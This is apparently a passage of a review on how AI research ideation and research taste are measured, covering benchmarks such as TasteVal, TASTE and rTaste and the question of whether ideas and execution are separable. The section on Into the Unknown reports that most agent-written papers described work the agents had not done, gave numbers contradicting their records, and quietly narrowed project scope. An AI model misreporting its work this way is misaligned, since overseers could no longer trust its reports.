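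Research funders have much more data on this question. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores tended to have better results, even after allowing for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The data covered only funded grants, so reviewers had already removed most of the proposals they considered weak, which probably makes their judgement look less useful than it was.

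Grant review therefore seems to have some predictive value, but a 15% difference in average citations is a weak basis for choosing between two projects. Unlike blind reviewers of AI and human ideas, who see only the proposal, grant reviewers also know who will do the work, and statistical controls may not capture everything they know about an applicant.

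## Whether having ideas and carrying them out are separate abilities

Grant reviewers pay attention to the applicant because the same idea can succeed in one laboratory and fail in another. A test of ideation has to remove the effect of whoever does the work, which is possible only if having ideas and carrying them out are separable. That could mean several things:

- People can describe an idea without describing how to implement it.
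- Testers can measure the quality of ideas without also measuring skill at execution.
- A person or system can possess one ability without the other.

Descriptions of ideas often leave out more than their writers realise. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test of whether written ideas are specific enough to implement, counts an idea as ready if a competent implementer could build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. An idea isn't ready if two competent implementers could make different choices that change what the method is. In one example, a proposal compares a new model with a conventional one of matching size but doesn't specify how many of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) should be active, so an implementer who picks a number is completing part of the idea.

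Testers can measure ideation and execution separately by holding one of them fixed. If several models propose ideas and the same program carries them all out, differences in the results should come mostly from the ideas. *IdeaScientist* points out that without such a control, it is hard to tell whether a system succeeded because of its ideas or its execution.

Showing that a system can have one ability without the other requires a different kind of evidence, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Some people with brain damage understand speech fairly well but struggle to produce it. That alone could just mean that speaking is harder, so any damage affects it first. But other patients speak fluently and understand little, and a difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns.

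In research, a double dissociation would require one system to have better ideas than another but be worse at carrying ideas out. If a single general ability determined both skills, and both improved with it, the system with more of that ability would do at least as well at both, except by chance. A reliable reversal in ranking would therefore show that ideation and execution depend at least partly on different things, though they could still have a lot in common. Finding a system that executes well but has poor ideas isn't enough, because having good ideas may be harder.

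### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problems, so it measures only the design and interpretation of experiments, which they call experimental taste. To keep coding ability out of the measurement, they divide the work between two agents:

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words.
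2. A monitoring model rejects the description if it dictates code or leaves research decisions open.
3. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them.
4. The Researcher reads the report, but never the code, and designs the next experiment.

This continues until the experiments use up their 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed. Each model makes six attempts at each of eight tasks, which include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to avoid contamination, but they published one unused task, in which the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

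The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and limits, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. They seem to have needed practice at describing experiments. About 75% of the human descriptions that the monitor rejected were too vague, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

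Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. If the best expert finishes after 40 hours with a score the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes behind after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn compare models far from the expert level with another model of similar age and convert the result.

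The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the quality of the final submission, regardless of computing time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
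| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. It refused one task, but comparing everyone on the other seven barely changes the result. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and models do much better on some than others. The interval also leaves out uncertainty in the expert baseline, which comes from about three people per task.

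Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final results have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold because small improvements late in a run can take many hours, so a model that ends slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score long before. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above the weak solution than the best experts did. The faster trend describes how soon a model reaches a given score, so it does not show that the quality of research is doubling every three months.

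The results may also depend on the model knowing what counts as success. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the data that the Researcher normally uses to check its progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never worked under these conditions, so they might have slowed down too. But researchers usually have to work out for themselves how to measure progress, and the normal version of TasteVal provides the scoring rule and data for doing so.

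### What the split changes

Dividing the roles might hide some of a model's taste, because a Researcher that can't see the code may miss the reason for a strange result. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The small difference is some reassurance that testers can remove the coding without badly distorting the measurement, but the comparison is imprecise, and the ratio between the two figures could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67.

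The equal results don't show that experimental taste and coding are separate abilities. The Coder was also Opus 4.8, so equally good coding skills were available in both conditions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a researcher who has good ideas but has never written code. The two arrangements also differed in ways whose effects may have cancelled out. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but checked its scores half as often, and it cost about half as much.

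More importantly, the Researcher still learned the result of each experiment before designing the next one. TasteVal therefore separates the design of experiments from coding, but it doesn't separate ideas from the feedback that execution provides. A model could do well by proposing something ordinary and responding sensibly to what went wrong, an ability that a proposal written before any experiments doesn't test.

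Changing how much the Researcher thinks gives better evidence that testers can measure experimental taste separately from coding. With the Coder unchanged, Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. The intervals overlap, but one would expect this trend if the test responds to the quality of the experiments.

### Having a machine carry out the ideas

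In TasteVal, one Researcher develops a line of work over many experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested ideas in bulk instead. Their program takes an idea in ordinary language, has a language model change existing code to implement it, runs the experiment and returns a score. They could therefore test hundreds of ideas at a time, whereas their 2025 study needed a person to carry out each one.

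Models proposed ideas for two problems. The pre-training problem was to train a small language model to a given accuracy at predicting text in as little time as possible. The post-training problem was to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. Proposals could range from a new training method to a different setting for an existing one.

Whether an idea ran at all depended heavily on which model implemented it. On the post-training problem, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. On the pre-training problem, switching from Sonnet to GPT-5 lowered the share from 90% to 78%. The ideas were the same, so a score based on results would have made Sonnet look worse at ideation when GPT-5 wrote the code.

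GPT-5 may have been the weaker implementer, since its own ideas also ran less often than those of the Claude models. Alternatively, Sonnet may have been better at filling in details missing from its own descriptions. Having Sonnet implement GPT-5's ideas could distinguish these explanations. If more of those ideas ran than when GPT-5 implemented them, GPT-5 would be the weaker implementer. If fewer ran, each model would seem to be better at implementing its own ideas. Si and colleagues used only GPT-5 as the shared implementer, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

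TasteVal partly protects against this problem because its Coder sends back incomplete descriptions instead of guessing. But a fixed implementer can still favour ideas that are easy for it to carry out, so a model that proposes simple experiments may do better than one whose good ideas are too difficult for the Coder.

Yu and colleagues found that ideas can make a difference when the implementer stays the same. They gave proposals from their own ideation system to the experiment-running part of *The AI Scientist-v2*, a successor to the 2024 program. On eight machine-learning tasks, this combination won 75.0% of its comparisons with other AI systems, while *The AI Scientist-v2* won 56.2% using its own ideas. But the average improvements were very close (0.167 and 0.160 on the benchmark's scale). For one task, Yu and colleagues couldn't find the proposed mechanism in the saved code, so the score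 may have had little to do with the idea.

### Learning from the results

A program that can carry out ideas can also use the results to produce better ones. Si and colleagues tried this with evolutionary search. In the first round, a model proposes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, and the program tests them all. In later rounds, the model receives earlier ideas with their scores, then writes some new ideas by combining the successful ones and others by trying something different. The share of ideas produced by combination gradually increases.

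Within ten rounds, the search had improved a good deal on the starting code for both problems:

| | Post-training (accuracy) | Pre-training (time) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from quite different groups. For post-training, the AI was compared with a class of Stanford graduate students who had the same problem as an assignment, and its lead of 0.6 points over the best of them could easily be luck. The pre-training figure comes from a public leaderboard where researchers had been competing to set records. The best human solution there was more than nine times as fast as the AI's.

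Simplification and tuning also contributed a lot to the search's best post-training result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet removed two standard corrections from the training method, found that this worked better, and then adjusted the settings. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding clearly better solutions over successive rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

The most useful comparison for separability is between the search and a version without feedback. On the pre-training problem, Si and colleagues had GPT-5 propose up to 240 ideas without seeing any results. The search tested the same number over three rounds, and from the second round onwards its best idea was clearly better than the best of these. GPT-5 therefore had better ideas when it could see how earlier ones had turned out, so a test that requires all the ideas in advance would underestimate what it can do as a researcher.

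Feedback was less successful when Si and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. On the post-training problem, the average score of the model's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best score in each round, which usually matters more for research, showed no clear upward trend.

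Part of the rise in the average may not reflect better ideas at all. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, so:

average score = share of ideas that ran × average accuracy of those that ran

If the ideas that ran averaged 45% throughout, an increase in the share that ran from 56% to 76% would explain the whole improvement. The 45% is an assumption, but the training did favour ideas that were easy to implement. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run, and the model learned to reason less. On the pre-training problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of the 128 by the end. One swapped a standard component for a similar one, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model.

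The reward was meant to teach the model to have effective ideas, but it also taught it what the implementer could carry out. With a stronger implementer, complex ideas would fail less often and the training might go differently. Si and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition, but stopped when they saw no clear early gains.

### Good at one and bad at the other

Some recent experiments suggest that AI systems are better at the engineering side of research than at the judgement it requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

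The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the human researchers' first approaches. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. The human reviewers gave the two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

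The agents started with reasonable ideas, so it would be too simple to say they could execute but not ideate. Their main weakness was in deciding what a disappointing result meant and what to try next. This is surprising because the same model came close to the best experts on TasteVal, which tests something similar. The most obvious difference is that TasteVal provides a score after each experiment, while Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an open question with no such measure. There were only two papers, though, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them.

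*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed TasteVal's division of labour by having scientists supply the ideas. The scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, provided unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents then tried to carry out each follow-up. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

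An expert's good idea was therefore not enough. But the agents still had to make many research decisions, because about half of the follow-ups were exploratory and required an agent to work out which experiment would answer the question. Lee and colleagues also noticed that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned failing approaches and quietly reduced the project's scope. Kirgis and colleagues had seen some of the same problems. If the same weaknesses appear whether or not a person supplies the idea, the agents may be weak at something that both ideation and execution need, such as recognising when work isn't good enough.

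Together, these results and TasteVal's resemble a double dissociation. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher compute multiplier than GPT-6 Astra on TasteVal (2.30 against 1.60), but on *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of the 15 problems and Opus 5.5 on four.

This is weak evidence. The difference on TasteVal could be chance, and the two models' final results there were almost equal. GPT-6 Astra also judged *Into the Unknown*, so it may have scored its own work more generously. And an integrity check measures honest reporting as well as skill. A proper test would vary one role at a time with the same models, first pairing different Researchers with one Coder, as TasteVal does, and then having different Coders implement one set of experiments, which TasteVal does not do.

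TasteVal also gives weak support to the view that a single general ability is behind everything. Its compute multipliers closely follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' general capability. A pair of trend lines based on the index, one for models released before December 2025 and one for later models, accounts for 95% of the variation in the multipliers, but a similar pair based only on release dates accounts for 96%. Almost any two abilities that improved between 2023 and 2026 would be closely correlated, so the correlation is little evidence about whether one could improve without the other.

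### Ideas that come from doing the work

A more basic objection is that nobody could have good research ideas without experience carrying out research. Many ideas are responses to something that went wrong or looked odd. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystals were not supposed to have. This led to the discovery of quasicrystals and a Nobel Prize. Someone who only planned experiments and read summaries might never have seen the pattern, or might have read a report that called it an error.

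Researchers would need fewer experiments if they could predict the results. In another part of TasteVal, models tried to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments from the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608, while random variation alone would give an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Prediction can therefore replace some experiments, but a model that never sees results would still miss much of what it could learn from them.

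Another version of the objection concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgements that people can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that expertise always includes some. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, apply this to systems that learn mainly from published text. Their argument, which they restrict to the natural sciences, goes roughly as follows:

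1. Good scientific judgement depends on practical knowledge and on knowing what has failed.
2. Publications leave out most of both.
3. Language models learn their science mainly from publications.
4. So language models lack something that good scientific judgement depends on.

Publications leave out some of what researchers know. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions instructions such as "overnight" and "washed thoroughly", whose meaning depends on the habits of a field or laboratory. Bisht and colleagues add that an experienced researcher can tell that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain why. Many of the scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match this kind of skill.

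How serious the problem is depends on whether a system can recover the missing knowledge in some other way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, studied this for programs that try to reproduce a paper's code. They adapt three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins, and define each by what an agent would need in order to make a decision that the paper doesn't settle:

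| Kind of tacit knowledge | What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The code of related papers | How a method adapts an earlier component |
| Somatic | The results of running the code | Whether a training log looks right |
| Collective | Many implementations from across the field | The usual way to prepare the data |

Somatic knowledge is the hardest kind to reconcile with separability, because by definition the agent can't get it from the paper or the code of related papers. But what counts as somatic depends on the agent, since a more capable one might work out from reading what a weaker one has to discover by trial and error. On 40 recent papers, Li and colleagues' system came within about 10% of the official code's performance on average, so at least in computing, a program can recover much of what papers leave out. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*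 (2026) describes a similar test in astronomy of whether agents can restore the missing steps in published methods.

Premise 3 may also be going out of date, since developers can train models on experimental results, as Si and colleagues did. One of Bisht and colleagues' own examples shows that records of failure can be enough. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds, and it outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new ones. This result supports the claim that knowledge of failures improves ideas, but it counts against the claim that whoever has the ideas must also have done the work, because the model had done none of the experiments.

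Someone who has never run an experiment may misjudge what is feasible and propose one that would take ten years or need equipment that doesn't exist. Feasibility also depends on who will do the work, as the drop from 84% to 42% suggests. An ideator could learn an implementer's limits from experience, but the reinforcement-learning results show that it might then propose only simple things, because that is the easiest way to avoid failure.

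The usual reply to these objections is that human laboratories divide the roles too. A senior scientist may propose a project that students and technicians carry out. The two parts can also happen decades apart, as when Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964 and thousands of experimenters at CERN detected the particle in 2012. Some AI systems divide the work in a similar way. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), one agent receives ideas and may choose how to implement them, but it must report a disappointing result instead of substituting a different approach.

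The reply shows that the same person needn't do both jobs on a given project, but not that someone could become good at ideation without ever having carried out ideas. Most senior scientists spent years running experiments before they began to delegate, and they stay in close contact with the people doing the work. In TasteVal, a Researcher could ask a third agent how the Coder was getting on. All the human experts did so, with a median of 28 questions per run. The models asked questions in about 69% of their runs, with a median of four in those runs. A model that writes proposals from published papers has neither the experience nor the contact. The human division of labour therefore supports tests like TasteVal, where results keep coming back, more than it supports judging ideation from proposals alone.

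## Judging which research is worth doing

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal gives every model a problem and a score to improve. Outside a test, somebody first has to decide that the problem is worth the time and money. People still seem to make most of these decisions. In a risk assessment from early 2026, the evaluation group METR looked at agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*).

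### Choosing problems and choosing experiments

The two main parts of research taste are choosing problems, which overlaps with what psychologists call problem finding, and experimental taste, which TasteVal measures. In the chain-of-verification project, deciding to work on language models' falsehoods was a choice of problem, and deciding to hide the draft from the model was a choice of experiment.

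Choices between experiments are easier to score than choices between projects because the experiments share a goal. The chain-of-verification team could run its method with and without the hidden draft and see which version made fewer mistakes. The team could not have used such a comparison to decide whether to work on falsehoods or on social bias, because the two projects would have improved different things. Someone choosing between them has to weigh how much each problem matters, how likely each project is to succeed, and how much other people have already done.

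Where there is a shared goal, better choices can measurably improve results. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which of an agent's candidate solutions was most promising, so that the agent didn't have to run them all. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first.

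In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested choices of this kind using records of agents' past work in software engineering and machine learning. They looked for points where two attempts at the same task took different directions, or where an agent later gave up one approach for another. The model is given the record up to that point and has to pick the direction that turned out better. An answer counts only if it is correct with the options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

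The models averaged 62.3% accuracy when the record already contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0% when settling the question would take substantial further work. In the second case the models may have lacked the information they needed, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

### Agreeing with experts

For choices of problem there is rarely a record of how both options turned out, so test designers often use experts' preferences instead. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then judged them:

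1. Four researchers separately scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5.
2. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.
4. They let each proposal appear at most ten times, which left 92 comparisons among 50 proposals.

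To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and among 19 AI models, only Fable 5 scored above the range that chance could easily explain, and only narrowly. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest.

The experts agreed much less before Baig and colleagues selected the comparisons. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion.

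| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all 353 comparisons slipped from 53% to 49% after discussion. It reached 68% only in the 65 comparisons where researchers felt strongly about their judgements afterwards. Talking to a colleague may have helped people work out which of their opinions were well founded, without bringing opinions closer in general. With so few comparisons, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

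The gap between Fable 5 (60%) and the researchers (77%) is also less certain than it appears. The researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a partner. Four proposals each appear in ten comparisons, and without those four, human agreement falls to about 70% while Fable 5 scores 62%. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 correct answers, and one of them supplied 38, so a model can lose a lot of points by disagreeing with one person.

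Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered their question. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to dwell on this, but the models' explanations often relied on it when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right in 69% of comparisons between proposals for different questions and 31% of comparisons between proposals for the same question. Hiding the question raised the second figure to 47%, although there were only 18 same-question comparisons.

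Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each comparison was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers on importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers on novelty correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with their own. The novelty answers therefore captured something related to the researchers' choices, but it had little influence on the models' overall preferences.

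Another possible standard is what researchers plan to do next. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) took future directions recommended in recent machine-learning papers and paired each with a plausible direction from a similar paper. Eight models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the original paper's direction both times, so random guessing would score 25%. They scored between 45.0% and 67.5% on the 80 pairs. In a small pilot, people chose the original paper's direction 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would score 50%.

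A model could do well on this test without good judgement. Always choosing the option whose wording was closer to the paper's would score 80%, more than any of the models did. Differences in priorities also don't fully explain why the models disagreed with the authors. When Trehan and Chopra asked the models to predict what the authors would choose, about two thirds or more of the disagreements remained.

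### Learning from journals' decisions

Journals have been choosing which research to publish for decades, and anyone can see what they published. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether AI models could learn from these decisions. For management research, they reduced 120 recent articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. The task was to place each pitch in one of four tiers of 30, based on the standing of the journal that published the article.

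| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models in March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the same experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Four models fine-tuned on earlier articles and their tiers | 55.0–59.2% |

The experts agreed only slightly more than chance on which tier a pitch belonged to, with a kappa of 0.047 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more about which pitches were better than others, so part of their disagreement was over where to draw the lines between tiers.

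The frontier models also used the scale poorly. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two pitches from different tiers and asked which was better, three frontier models were right 74% to 79% of the time. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.0% to 84.3%. The general models could therefore often tell which ideas end up in better journals, and the four-tier scores understate this ability.

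The fine-tuned models may have learned which topics particular journals publish instead of what makes an idea good. Gong and colleagues doubt that surface clues explain the results, because the same models were close to chance before fine-tuning. But their performance before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because a model can't connect topics with tiers until it has seen examples. When they tested the management version of GPT-4.1 on seven other social sciences, its average fell from 55.0% to 37.9%. It had learned something that applied outside management, but much of its advantage depended on the field.

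Journal tiers are an imperfect standard for ideas because editors also saw the methods and results, which the pitches left out. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore get some tiers wrong. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers are a proxy for quality and that models trained on them may inherit journals' preference for incremental work.

### Running every experiment

Kanke's *rTaste* lets agents choose their own questions and then tests all of them. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with the code. A model worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team of separate copies. Each time, it:

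1. proposed five small experiments, each meant to show whether a direction deserved more work;
2. set a threshold for each result and estimated the probability of passing it;
3. ranked the five by how worthwhile they were.

A separate coding model attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones. AI models then rated 194 of them (47%) as sound, valuable and new. They judged that only 73 of those 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

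The agents were much less successful at picking the best of their own ideas. An agent's top-ranked idea matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the agent had written first (95% interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write their more obvious ideas first, and in 47% of cases they ranked the first one highest. Their top-ranked ideas were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

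The interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage. The agents also knew that every experiment would run whatever they said, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. An agent with money for only one experiment might choose more carefully.

Kanke measured the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments passed. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading just the paper and the five plans, so the agents' searches of the literature and code had not measurably improved their predictions.

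All of the quality ratings came from AI models, with no human ratings for comparison. Two of the three auditors were among the six models in the study. When Kanke planted defects in copies of ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals, which is some evidence that they can spot broken experiments. It is harder to check whether they can recognise valuable ones. They agreed moderately well with one another about value (kappas of 0.56 to 0.69), but this may reflect preferences that models share and researchers don't. Agents' rankings also agreed more with those of models from the same company.

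Even with a perfect set of results, the auditors would still have had to judge whether each question was worth asking, because running an experiment only settles whether its result passes the threshold. Passing is also an incomplete measure of success, since half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the agent's hypothesis.

### Does taste have a right answer?

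If experts barely agree about which research is worth doing, there may be no fact for a test to measure. But experts could also disagree because the question is hard. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

The 53% agreement in TASTE before discussion would then mean that each expert was right about 62% of the time. A majority vote of 25 such experts would be right about 90% of the time, so agreement can be this low even when there is a right answer. But 53% is also within sampling error of the 50% expected from random choices, so there may be no right answer. High agreement wouldn't settle whether one exists either, since experts can share a mistake or a fashion.

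Low agreement among judges makes some comparisons worthless. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers choose between human and AI proposals, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, as they would if they had chosen at random, so their choices might have split evenly even if one set of proposals was better.

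The results from Pan and colleagues are better evidence that a choice between two research directions can have a clear answer later, even if it looks like a matter of opinion beforehand. After two reviewers had seen how both directions turned out, they gave a clear preference in 172 of 200 judgements, and 170 of those matched the answer key. However, Pan and colleagues had kept only cases with clear outcomes, about a tenth of their candidates, and the two directions always shared a goal.

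One view is that taste is the ability to predict which research will prove fruitful. Another is that it is the shared preference of a community of competent researchers. These views conflict when the community is wrong. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A geologist who took it up in 1930 had good taste on the first view but, by the standards of the time, poor taste on the second.

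| | Taste as prediction | Taste as a community's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | What the research leads to | What qualified judges prefer |
| When testers can know it | After the work, sometimes decades later | Once the judges have answered |
| A model that disagrees with the experts | May be right | Is wrong by definition |
| Experts who disagree with one another | Some of them are mistaken | The standard is vague, or there is more than one community |
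| Main difficulties | Luck, and options that nobody pursued | Deciding who counts as a judge |

A model can do better than the research community on the first view, but not on the second, which requires it to match the community's preferences. Scoring a model on the first view takes many decisions, because a sensible choice can fail through bad luck. Testers also need to know what would have happened with the other option, so *rTaste* runs the low-ranked experiments too.

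Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two views in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They cite David Hume, who thought that good critics' combined opinions could set a standard for taste, and they treat citations as the scientific community's verdict. They define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over time, so a judge has good taste if it can predict impact. Their trained model picked the more cited of two papers 82.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 81.6% of the time without that training, but the papers dated from 2024 or earlier, so it may have already learned which ones became well known.

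Gong and colleagues object that citations also reflect a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They prefer to use journals' decisions as the standard, and they conclude that taste is partly a property of institutions because the publication record contains a pattern that individual editors can't reproduce. But that pattern isn't necessarily a good standard, since a model could learn just as reliably which topics were fashionable. Trehan and Chopra avoid this problem by not treating authors' choices as correct, so their test measures what models prefer but not whether those preferences are good.

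The reasons researchers gave for disagreeing in TASTE suggest that each view is right about part of taste. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About 32% came from misreadings, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which are mistakes or failures of communication. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. About 21% came from weighting or combining importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

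An example shows why the last two causes need different treatment. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of producing a benefit worth 3 units, and project B has a 20% chance of producing one worth 10. Their expected benefits are 1.8 and 2.0, so B is slightly better. A reviewer who thinks B's chance of success is only 15% will prefer A, and the results of enough similar projects could show whether that reviewer is too pessimistic. Another reviewer may accept the 20% but value B's benefit at 8 units, and so also prefer A. Experiments might never settle this second disagreement, because it is about how much the benefit matters.

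When a model and a researcher disagree because their priorities differ, a test can at most check whether the model follows priorities that somebody has stated. A test can check whose expectations about the results were right only if someone does the research. Baig and colleagues didn't carry out the proposals, so TASTE counted the researcher as correct whenever Fable 5 expected a different result.

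## Variety across many ideas

Researchers can each choose a promising project and still serve their field badly if they all choose the same one. Suppose ten laboratories each pursue a project with a 20% chance of success. If the projects are different and independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten pursue the same idea, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance is 20%, even though the average project is just as promising.

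Scoring ideas one at a time misses this difference. Reviewers compare each idea with the existing literature, not with the system's other ideas, so a system that wrote the same good proposal a thousand times could earn a good score each time. Ding and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a thousand ideas all count as novel but follow a handful of templates. In the 2024 Stanford study, each reviewer saw only two to seven ideas, and the agent had already removed its near-duplicates, so the reviewers had little chance of noticing repetition.

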